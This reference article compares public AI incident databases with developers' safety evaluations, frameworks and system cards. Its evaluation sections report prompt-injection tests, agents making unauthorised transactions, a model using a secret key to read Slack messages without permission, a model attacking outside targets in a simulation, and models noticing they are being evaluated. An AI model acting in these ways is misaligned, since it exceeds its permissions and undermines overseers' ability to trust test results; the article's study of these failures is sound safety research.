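# Do real AI incidents come from the hazards that safety evaluations test for?

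## AI incidents, safety evaluations and how to compare them

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident is an event in which the development or use of an AI system led to harm. A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI model could or would do something dangerous. Developers run many of these tests before they release a model. Evaluations produce scores on tasks that researchers designed in advance, such as finding a flaw in software. Evidence about incidents comes from news stories, court filings and regulators' notices, which several public databases collect.

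Comparing AI incidents with safety evaluations can show whether developers test for the things that go wrong. The comparison takes care because databases define incidents differently and evaluations measure different things. Many harmful events also start outside the model, for instance with a badly set permission or a dishonest employee.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

A common starting point is the definition of an AI incident published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts an event as an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights or of certain legal duties, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Injury to health includes psychological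 harm, and damage to property includes financial loss. Training a model on protected works can infringe copyright, and so cause harm, before the developer has deployed the model widely.

Perset and Aranda call an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard. This reference uses the word slightly more broadly, to mean any possible source of harm, whether or not harm has yet followed. Help with building a biological weapon is a hazard in this sense, even if it isn't tied to a particular event. Realised harm is harm that a real person or organisation has suffered. For example, a researcher who shows in a laboratory that a car's software misreads a stop sign has demonstrated a hazard, and the harm is realised if the car hits a pedestrian.

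Near misses fall between incidents and hazards, and databases classify them differently. The OECD counts them as hazards. The AI Incident Database (AIID), the oldest of the public collections, counts them as incidents and calls them "near harm". Its rules, set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), require that events could readily have ended in harm and that something outside the system prevented it. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power meets this definition, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard was built in. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights as a real example of near harm.

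The AIID has a separate category, the "issue", for dangers that are not tied to an event. It corresponds roughly to the OECD's "hazard". Aviation uses the word "incident" differently. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that in aviation an "accident" involves death or substantial damage, while an "incident" is an event that sharply raised the risk of an accident.

### Three public databases

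Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on the AIID in late 2018. Aviation and nuclear power study their failures systematically, and he wanted AI companies to stop repeating one another's mistakes, as McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. Anyone can submit a source, and human editors decide how to handle it. They distinguish a report, which is a single article, filing or notice, from an incident, which is the event that one or more reports describe. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

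A case needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or credible near harm, and at least one adequate source to enter the collection as an incident. The AI system must also have played a causal part, though it need not be the main cause. Editors judge this by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The database records what sources allege, so an entry is not a finding of fault.

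Two of the guide's exclusions matter for any comparison with evaluations. Editors normally leave out errors that stay inside testing, so a model's failure on a safety test does not by itself count as an incident. They also leave out routine outages, however many users complain, unless they cause consequential damage such as interrupting emergency care. A count of AIID entries will therefore miss many operational faults in AI services.

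These rules are presumptions, and the database does include some test results. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched it for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Three of the twelve matching entries for 2025 reported safety tests. An entry also reveals little about the scale of harm. Some of the twelve concerned one person, while others summarised warnings about large groups of users, and the total was between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm.

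The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor leaves the sorting to software. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, reads more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The monitor takes the events that carry an AI-related tag, about 1,000 a day.
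2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models then label each article separately, and if the articles disagree with the event's label, the most common label wins.
4. Another language model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm and the country. Software finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and the model judges whether the new event belongs with any of them.

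The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. AIID editors, however, attach a lawsuit filed a year later to the original incident. One harmful episode can therefore be a single entry in the AIID and several in the monitor.

The third collection is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and is independent of government and industry. Human curators review submissions from the public. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC especially asks for cases with demonstrable harm and cases in which a system's secrecy contributed to a backlash. The repository's definition of an incident,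 quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), covers public events that cause or "potentially" cause harm. It also includes ordinary algorithms and automation that many people would not call AI.

All three databases keep growing, so any count is accurate only for its date. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify AIID entries by risk and severity, covered 1,600 incidents in November 2026. *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, a study from March 2026, used 7,027 entries from the OECD monitor and 1,478 from the AIAAIC.

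Adding these figures together would count many events twice. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three databases as of early September 2026. They rechecked whether each OECD entry involved actual harm and an AI system that contributed to it, and combined duplicates. Of the 9,001 incidents left since the start of 2016, 2,872 came from the AIID or the AIAAIC, and the other 6,129, about two thirds, appeared only in the OECD monitor, which sorts news automatically.

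### What a model evaluation measures

In a model evaluation, testers give a model tasks or prompts and score what it can do, tends to do or refuses to do. This report sorts evaluations into tests of capability, tendency and safeguards. Testers work in controlled settings and look for failures they have already thought of. Sidhu and colleagues point out that real use brings attacks, behaviour and purposes that testers cannot anticipate in this way, which is one reason to study incidents as well.

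A capability test measures the most a model can do when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. For example, a tester might give the model a program with a known security hole and check whether it can write attack code that works. Refusals would hide what the model can do, so testers may use a version with little or no training to refuse.

Tendency tests measure what a model does when it has a choice. For example, a tester might ask a model to repair software that fails an automatic check, but leave it free to delete the check instead. The result is the share of runs in which the model deletes the check, perhaps 4 in 100.

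Safeguard testing examines the protections around a capability: the model's trained refusals, the filters that scan prompts and answers, and the monitoring of user accounts. A tester might reword a forbidden request in several hundred ways and count how many versions get through.

A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of a good result on another. A model may be very good at writing attack code and still be reasonably safe to offer to the public if its safeguards hold. The damage caused by a model's tendencies depends heavily on where it runs. A model that deletes the wrong file once in a thousand tasks does little damage on a practice machine, but a great deal on a server that holds the only copy of a company's records. Testers usually run evaluations on their own computers, which lack the customer's access permissions, backups and staff.

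### Failures outside the model

Those surroundings can fail in ways of their own. This reference distinguishes five kinds of failure outside the model:

- An operational failure is a fault in running a system, such as a server bug, a misconfigured environment or a missing backup. Example: an AI service goes down and interrupts emergency care.
- A legal failure is harm that consists in, or follows from, breaking a legal duty. Example: a law firm files a court motion that contains errors generated by an AI tool.
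- In an insider failure, someone with authorised access misuses it or makes an unapproved change. Example: a Californian police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing, in a case on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page.
- An integration failure is a fault in how someone connected a model to data, tools or permissions. Example: a company lets its support chatbot change login details, and an attacker persuades it to hand over a customer's account.
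- In an organisational failure, a decision, an incentive or a review process lets a known or foreseeable problem through. Example: managers keep to a launch date after their own testers have reported the fault that later causes harm.

Existing schemes classify incidents differently. Atherton and McGregor suggest that editors think in terms of misuse, failure and security. The MIT AI Risk Repository, one of three schemes in the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. Those labels are useful for sorting thousands of records, but they do not distinguish a wrongly set permission, which an engineer can correct in minutes, from a hurried launch, which calls for a change in how the company makes decisions.

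One incident can have several causes. In the chatbot example, the attacker misused the system, the company gave it too much authority, and the model was too easily persuaded. If nobody reviewed the permissions before launch, there was an organisational failure too. Paeth and colleagues describe a more serious case, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud and many children went into foster care. A discriminatory algorithm was only part of the cause. If a tally includes every cause of each incident, the percentages will therefore add up to more than 100%. Counting only one cause per incident avoids this, but the result then depends on which cause whoever classified the incident judged most important.

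### Named, tested, reproduced

This reference uses three degrees of match to describe how closely evaluations correspond to an incident. The degrees were devised for this reference and are not standard in the field.

A hazard is *named* if a developer has listed it. The best-known lists are in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers set out severe hazards, the capability levels that trigger action, and the safeguards they will then require. A framework hazard is one listed in such a policy, for example biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A hazard is *tested* if some evaluation measures it. Researchers sometimes measure hazards that no developer has listed, so an incident's hazard can be tested without being named. An incident is *reproduced* if an evaluation recreates the circumstances that led to the harm, including the model's access and the missing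 checks.

An incident can come from a hazard that an evaluation tested for, but under conditions that the evaluation did not cover. In an invented example, a developer's list of hazards includes prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. The developer tests the model with emails that contain such instructions, and the model ignores them 99 times out of 100. A travel agency then connects the model to its mailbox and lets it issue refunds of any size. During a busy week, a manager switches off the step in which an employee approves each refund. An attacker sends 300 emails with hidden instructions, and the agency loses its cash reserve overnight.

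The evaluation named and tested the hazard but did not reproduce the incident, which involved a refund tool, a missing limit and a manager in a hurry. The good score also offered little protection against repeated attempts. If each email has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A model ten times as resistant would still have had about a 26% chance of failing. An employee checking each refund could have stopped the theft at either level of resistance.

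The test was still worth running, because a model that obeyed every hidden instruction would have lost the money to the first email. The developer also could not have known how the agency would set up its mailbox. "Not reproduced" describes how much a test differed from an event, not whether the developer, the customer or anyone else should have reduced that difference.

Every accident has some detail that no test contained, such as the day of the week or the name of the agency, so the third degree concerns only circumstances that mattered to the outcome. A circumstance does not count if the harm would probably have happened without it, which is close to the criterion AIID editors apply to the AI system itself. Outsiders can apply this criterion only to evaluations that developers or independent testers have described in public, so "not tested" and "not reproduced" mean that no published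 evaluation fits.

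## What developers test models for before release

Developers describe their safety testing in two kinds of document. Frontier safety frameworks cover a few severe hazards. System cards give the test results for a particular model and cover many more hazards, from invented facts to conversations with suicidal users. Neither kind of document includes a measure of whether a customer has given a model too much access or whether a company's own staff follow the rules.

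### Hazards in the frameworks and the EU code

OpenAI last updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025, and still described it as the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can show it complies with the European Union (EU) AI Act by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and must then supply a framework to the EU's AI Office.

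All four documents cover biological and chemical weapons. Google's framework and the EU code also cover radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists both as "research categories", a second tier of hazards that the company is studying but that do not yet meet its criteria for full treatment.

OpenAI's list, Google's list and the code all include cyberattacks. Anthropic tests for them at length, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the results separately from the evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy.

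All three companies also check whether their models could speed up AI research, which OpenAI calls "AI self-improvement". The worry is that capabilities might grow faster than society can manage the risks, as *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks* summarises it. A closely related hazard is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google merged the two in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update. Anthropic treats misalignment as a separate threat, and the EU code has a category for loss of control. OpenAI's research categories include several abilities that a misaligned model would need, such as copying itself, undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests.

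The documents differ most on manipulation. Google and the EU code list it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, and said it would address it through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. But OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU code and a Californian law, covers harmful manipulation along with cyberattacks, loss of control and the four kinds of weapon. Anthropic also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, and tests whether its models can run covert influence campaigns.

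Anthropic's policy has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original design, in which each capability level had required protections. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version and dropped the promise to pause unilaterally (Anthropic, 2026). The current policy contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, and regular risk reports with external review.

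The lists are short because the developers chose hazards for their severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A fraud that bankrupts one company falls far below that. OpenAI also requires the hazard to be plausible, measurable and new, and its harm to be immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Google DeepMind (2025) says it addresses risks in proportion to their severity.

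Aviation became safer largely by learning from crashes, but Stelling and colleagues argue that this method fails if the first accident is global or irreversible. AI capabilities may also improve before anyone has built adequate protections. On this view, developers have to test for such hazards even if they have never caused an incident.

### How a threshold works

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and require strong new protections, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's approach to the risk of biological and chemical weapons shows how a developer moves from identifying a threat to putting safeguards in place.

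Developers start with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and what currently stops them. Anthropic has two. In CB-1, a person with a basic technical background wants to make a known weapon, and a model crosses the threshold if it could give that person meaningful help. CB-2 covers new weapons. Anthropic considers rare expert talent the main obstacle to developing these, so a model crosses the threshold only if it could stand in for such experts.

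Some of the tests are automatic. For CB-2, these include designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered virus shells will still package genetic material. Other tests involve people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two such exercises in the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths. In the bacteriophage exercise, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths exercise. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for the work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

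Those figures suggest a powerful assistant, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

Anthropic's recent top models have reached CB-1, which triggers safeguards. The company offers the same underlying model in two versions. Fable is public and blocks certain biological tasks. Mythos has looser restrictions, and organisations must apply for access (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

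Developers have to use judgement to decide whether a model's scores cross a threshold. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but asked Anthropic to say what result would have crossed it. He disagreed with the same card's conclusion that the model had not crossed the threshold for accelerating AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research and development about 1.9 times as fast. On November 10, the day after the release, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

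Thresholds can also apply before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for such a model even during internal use. OpenAI encrypted the stored versions of the model, restricted access to them, monitored every session in which the model used tools, and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules.

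### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, then at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. They published a score for each company on each criterion, 780 in all, with supporting quotations and reasons.

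Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
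| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

In the assessment, most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified before. They worked from fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. Incident records could help fill that gap because they show hazards that developers did not think to list. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

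The scores measure written promises, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice, and many of the scores required subjective judgement. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their study predates the 2026 revisions by Anthropic and Google. It judged how companies plan for catastrophe, so a higher score would not mean that a company tests for more of the everyday harms in the incident databases.

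### What the system cards add

Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card two days later. Both cards contain long sections on hazards outside the companies' frameworks. Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 keeps the same main sections as its September card, judging by Mowshowitz's review, which follows the card's sections in order.

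The most familiar tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. OpenAI runs difficult conversations from real use through the model, without the product's filters, and counts how often the responses stay within its policies. It also has other AI models try to talk the model out of refusing. In one set, half the prompts came from an attacker model that was not used in training, to check that the model had not simply learned to resist familiar tricks. OpenAI and Anthropic also test whether models refuse harmless requests. Mythos 5.1 rarely did, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

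OpenAI tests how its models respond to users in distress by simulating long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so a conversation can deteriorate over many turns. OpenAI then measures the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. Separate tests for users under 18 cover subjects such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges. Anthropic's tests cover suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and child safety.

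OpenAI tests for invented facts using conversations in which users of earlier models reported an error. It checks whether the new model repeats that error and whether it makes any others. Anthropic asks factual questions that the model must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic also tests for bias, including political even-handedness, stereotypes in question answering and election integrity.

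Tests for flattery are harder to find. Anthropic's system card has no section on flattery, although it has sections on misleading users and on character traits. OpenAI began publishing results on flattery in 2025, after an update made ChatGPT praise users too readily.

Both cards have a separate section on prompt injection, for which academic researchers had already built tests such as the InjecAgent benchmark. On OpenAI's internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The security company Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 attacks selected from its own competitions. It estimated that an attacker with 15 tries had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 27.0% chance against Sol. Astra did worse on Gray Swan's test partly because the attacks were harder and partly because the model failed if any of the 15 tries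 succeeded. Gray Swan's test is closer to the situation of an attacker who can keep sending emails.

The newest tests concern agents that take actions nobody approved. OpenAI placed models in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales systems, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Each task had a safe solution. The results depended on whether the model also received a policy telling it when to stop and ask the user:

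| Share of tasks with an unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome, no confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any unwanted outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Destructive actions, no policy | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions, with the policy | 0.0% | 0.0% |

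A written instruction prevented more than half of the unwanted outcomes for Sol. A customer who left it out would have had a considerably more dangerous agent, even with the same model.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to models, and let Astra and Sol each take the next turn. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's as seriously misaligned. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without the user's explicit permission.

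Some evaluations now start from incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built one after models attacked real open-source software projects. It gave Astra a difficult security exercise in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra carried out malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. An explicit ban reduced this to 2 of 500. The evaluation comes close to reproducing an incident in the sense used here.

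Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside tester of deception and sabotage, had the same difficulty. At Astra's highest reasoning setting, 50.6% of Apollo's samples contained a mention of being evaluated. Apollo therefore treated the low rates of misbehaviour as weak evidence about the model's real tendencies. The same doubt applies to any test of tendencies that a model can recognise as a test.

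### A narrow and a broad reading of "tested for"

The first five rows of this table list the hazards that developers test for on a narrow reading, which counts a hazard only if a framework or the EU code names it and an evaluation measures it. All the rows count on a broad reading, which accepts any published evaluation, including all those in the system cards. A dash means that the document does not list the hazard as its own category. "Yes" in the last column means that at least one of the two September cards reports a relevant test.

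| Hazard | OpenAI framework | Anthropic policy | Google framework | EU code | System cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Biological, chemical | Biological, chemical | All four kinds | All four kinds | Yes |
| Large cyberattacks | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Faster AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Misalignment or loss of control | Under study | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
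| Harmful manipulation | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compliance with harmful requests | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Poor responses to users in distress | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Invented facts | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Bias | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Flattery | – | – | – | – | Earlier OpenAI cards |
| Prompt injection | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Everyday unsanctioned actions by agents | – | – | – | – | Yes |

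For many incidents, the answer depends on whether we use the narrow or the broad reading. A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, for example, matches a tested hazard only on the broad reading.

The two readings also differ in what follows from a bad result. Crossing a framework threshold calls for specific safeguards, whereas the company decides how to respond to a poor score on bias or refusals. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model, acting as an agent, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model in the comparison. That score alone did not prevent Anthropic from releasing the model that month, though the release may well have been reasonable, since the test was run without the extra safeguards in Anthropic's product.

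Several common sources of trouble are missing even from the broad reading:

- Access rights. OpenAI's workplace tests include complicated permissions, but OpenAI's own testers set them. The results cannot show whether a bank or a travel agency will limit what its agent can do.
- Staff conduct. A test of a model does not reveal whether an employee will change its instructions without approval or look up a former partner in a database.
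- Data licensing. Anthropic's card states that its web crawler respects website operators' instructions and does not enter password-protected pages. That is a description of company practice, with no test attached. The EU code has a chapter on copyright, which asks for a company policy.
- Deployers' procedures. Whether a customer keeps backups, or a lawyer checks citations before filing them, is outside the developer's laboratory.

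Model evaluations are unsuitable for checking most of these. An auditor could check permissions and a lawyer could check licences without prompting the model.

The frameworks address some security and management problems by other means. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve policies it compared. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers reviews of code changes and the security of the model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model. Google's April update raised one of its security standards and added a governance section that the commentary on version 3.1 calls thin. These measures mainly protect the developer's own models and systems, and could stop an employee from stealing a model's weights, for example. They would not stop a police officer from misusing a licence-plate database that another company had built.

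## What studies of incident databases say about causes

Four studies have sorted large numbers of incidents by cause or type of risk, which helps show how much of the recorded harm came from hazards that safety evaluations test for. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, studied a random sample of 200 incidents for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies every incident in the AIID. Allmendinger and colleagues classified the 9,001 incidents they had merged from the three public databases.

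The most useful estimate comes from Li and colleagues' counts: at most 63% of their incidents involved a development failure or malicious use, the two kinds of cause that model evaluations mainly address. On the narrow reading, which includes only hazards in the frameworks or the EU code, the share in a separate set of incidents is about 2%, or at most about 9% if every influence operation counts.

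| Study | Incidents | Databases | Coder | Labels for each incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 499 | AIID, AIAAIC | Two researchers | Every failure that contributed |
| Hoffmann | 200 | AIID | The author | One or more mechanisms |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,600 | AIID | A language model | One risk type |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 | AIID, AIAAIC, OECD | Language models, with human checks | One risk type and one layer |

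All four depend on what journalists and members of the public chose to report, and none includes data on how much AI systems were used, so their incident counts can't be converted into rates.

### Causes of incidents with generative AI

Li and colleagues searched the AIID and the AIAAIC for incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD monitor because software selects its entries and its definition of an incident is broader. Two authors practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and met regularly to settle disagreements. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms, up to two groups that suffered them, and every contributing failure.

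When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed the worst outcome. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and the coders treated this as a wrong decision that had seriously harmed the user.

They grouped 14 kinds of failure by the stage at which each one arises:

| Stage | Incidents | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data (86), poor training data (25) |
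| Development and evaluation | 118 | Invented facts (56), output that did not suit the context (36), weakness against adversarial prompts (19), failed safeguards (13) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer had not anticipated (6), unclear information about the model's limits (3) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper professional use (23) |

The counts for the four stages add up to 540, more than the 499 incidents, because one incident can have several causes. For example, when a chatbot invented court citations, the coders recorded both the model's error and the user's failure to check them.

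Within the development stage, too, the separate kinds of failure add up to 126, but the stage total is 118. Each stage total therefore appears to count an incident only once, so dividing it by 499 gives a share of incidents.

Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a faked image, and the usual cause was malicious or unwelcome use. Harm to users came mainly from development failures, especially invented facts. Li and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's capabilities mostly protect its users, and that protecting everyone else also requires evaluations of how people use the system.

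### An upper limit on what evaluations could address

Development failures contributed to 118 of the 499 incidents (24%). These failures most closely match what model evaluations test, since system cards report testing models for invented facts, safeguards and resistance to adversarial prompts.

Developers also test whether models comply with harmful requests, so a generous count would add all 198 incidents of malicious use. Some incidents may involve both kinds of failure, so the combined total is at most 118 + 198 = 316, or 63%. The remaining incidents, at least 183 (37%), involve issues such as developers' collection of training data, AI-generated work replacing an artist's, and students cheating.

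Li and colleagues assign poor training data to the design stage, but developers test for some of its effects, such as bias. Adding all 25 incidents attributed to poor training data raises the limit to 341, or 68%, and leaves at least 158 incidents.

The real share is probably well below either limit, mainly because testing one model does not restrain people who use another. When Li and colleagues could identify the tool used to fake nude images, it ran on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. A company can train its own model to refuse such requests, but it has no control over that tool. Models also lack the context to detect bad intent, as Hoffmann points out, so a safeguard strict enough to block every fraudulent email would also block many honest ones.

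Both limits may also include incidents whose hazards the developer never tested for, or tested under different conditions.

### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann used more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated to derive six mechanisms by which AI systems led to harm. Those incidents were not a random sample, so she then applied the mechanisms to 200 incidents chosen at random from the AIID.

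In three of the mechanisms, somebody intends the harm:

- Harm by design: the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose. Amazon India allegedly rigged its search results to favour its own products over competitors'.
- Misuse: a user turns an ordinary system to harmful ends. Users of the forum 4chan made hateful recordings in celebrities' voices with software from the company ElevenLabs.
- Attacks on AI systems: an attacker makes the system misbehave. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users found prompts that made it give instructions for crimes. Most other attacks in the database were experiments by researchers.

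In the other three, the harm is unintentional:

- AI failure: the system makes errors, malfunctions or produces biased results. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy. It miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people in the programme.
- Failure of human oversight: the people who should catch the system's mistakes do not.
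- Integration harm: the system works as intended but does not suit its surroundings. Chicago's police installed microphones that detect gunfire. The alerts led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier level, and officers reached emergency callers more slowly.

Integration harm, unlike the integration failures defined earlier, occurs even though everything is connected correctly. In Chicago the equipment worked, but the police had too few officers to answer the alerts without delaying responses to other calls.

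Hoffmann's example of failed oversight comes from the United Kingdom, where immigrants had to pass an English test. The testing organisation, ETS, used voice-recognition software to find people who had taken the test on behalf of others. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two employees had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, yet they found more than half of the flagged tests invalid and marked the rest as questionable. The government cancelled visas and began deportations.

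Hoffmann suggests that the reviewers trusted the machine too much and based their judgement on its answer. A proper accuracy test might have revealed the fault, but so would checking the overall rate, since it was implausible that almost everyone had cheated.

AI failure was the most common mechanism in her random sample, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48 incidents, she could not tell whether a developer had built a harmful system or a user had misused an ordinary one. Most incidents involved unintentional harm, although this partly reflects her decision to classify harm as unintentional unless there was evidence of intent.

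Some test of the system might have helped in 45% of the incidents, which seems to support more testing. Hoffmann argues that either existing tests are not good enough or developers and deployers do not use them properly. But many of the systems in her examples do a single job, such as matching faces or helping to steer a car, and the frameworks and system cards for general-purpose models do not cover them. The share of incidents that developers of frontier models address with their own tests must therefore be smaller than 45%.

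Hoffmann also concludes that a system's capability has so far been a poor predictor of whether it will cause harm. That would be a reason to doubt frameworks that rely on capability thresholds. But her evidence is weaker for the hazards those frameworks cover, because past incidents cannot include harms that require abilities no system had yet.

### The growing share of fraud

Deliberate harm is much more prominent in the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Malicious use is its largest category, followed by the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The language model that classifies its incidents labels about half of them as intentional. Most of the malicious incidents fall under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", and the AI systems involved are most often used to make deepfake videos.

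The share of incidents involving fraud rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, and so did the share that people caused on purpose. The share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell over the same period, but that does not mean systems failed less often, because a category's share also falls when other categories grow faster. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents.

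Allmendinger and colleagues used the same list of 24 risk types in seven broad groups. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each incident from its records and linked articles, and had to support every label with a quotation. When the type was unclear, the label depended first on who drove the harm. Incidents in which a person deliberately used AI to hurt others went under malicious use, while those in which the system went wrong by itself usually went under misinformation or system failures.

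Of the 9,001 incidents, 3,828 (43%) were classified as malicious use, and 13% fell in the group for system safety, failures and limitations. The fraud category here also includes extortion and sexual deepfakes of individuals.

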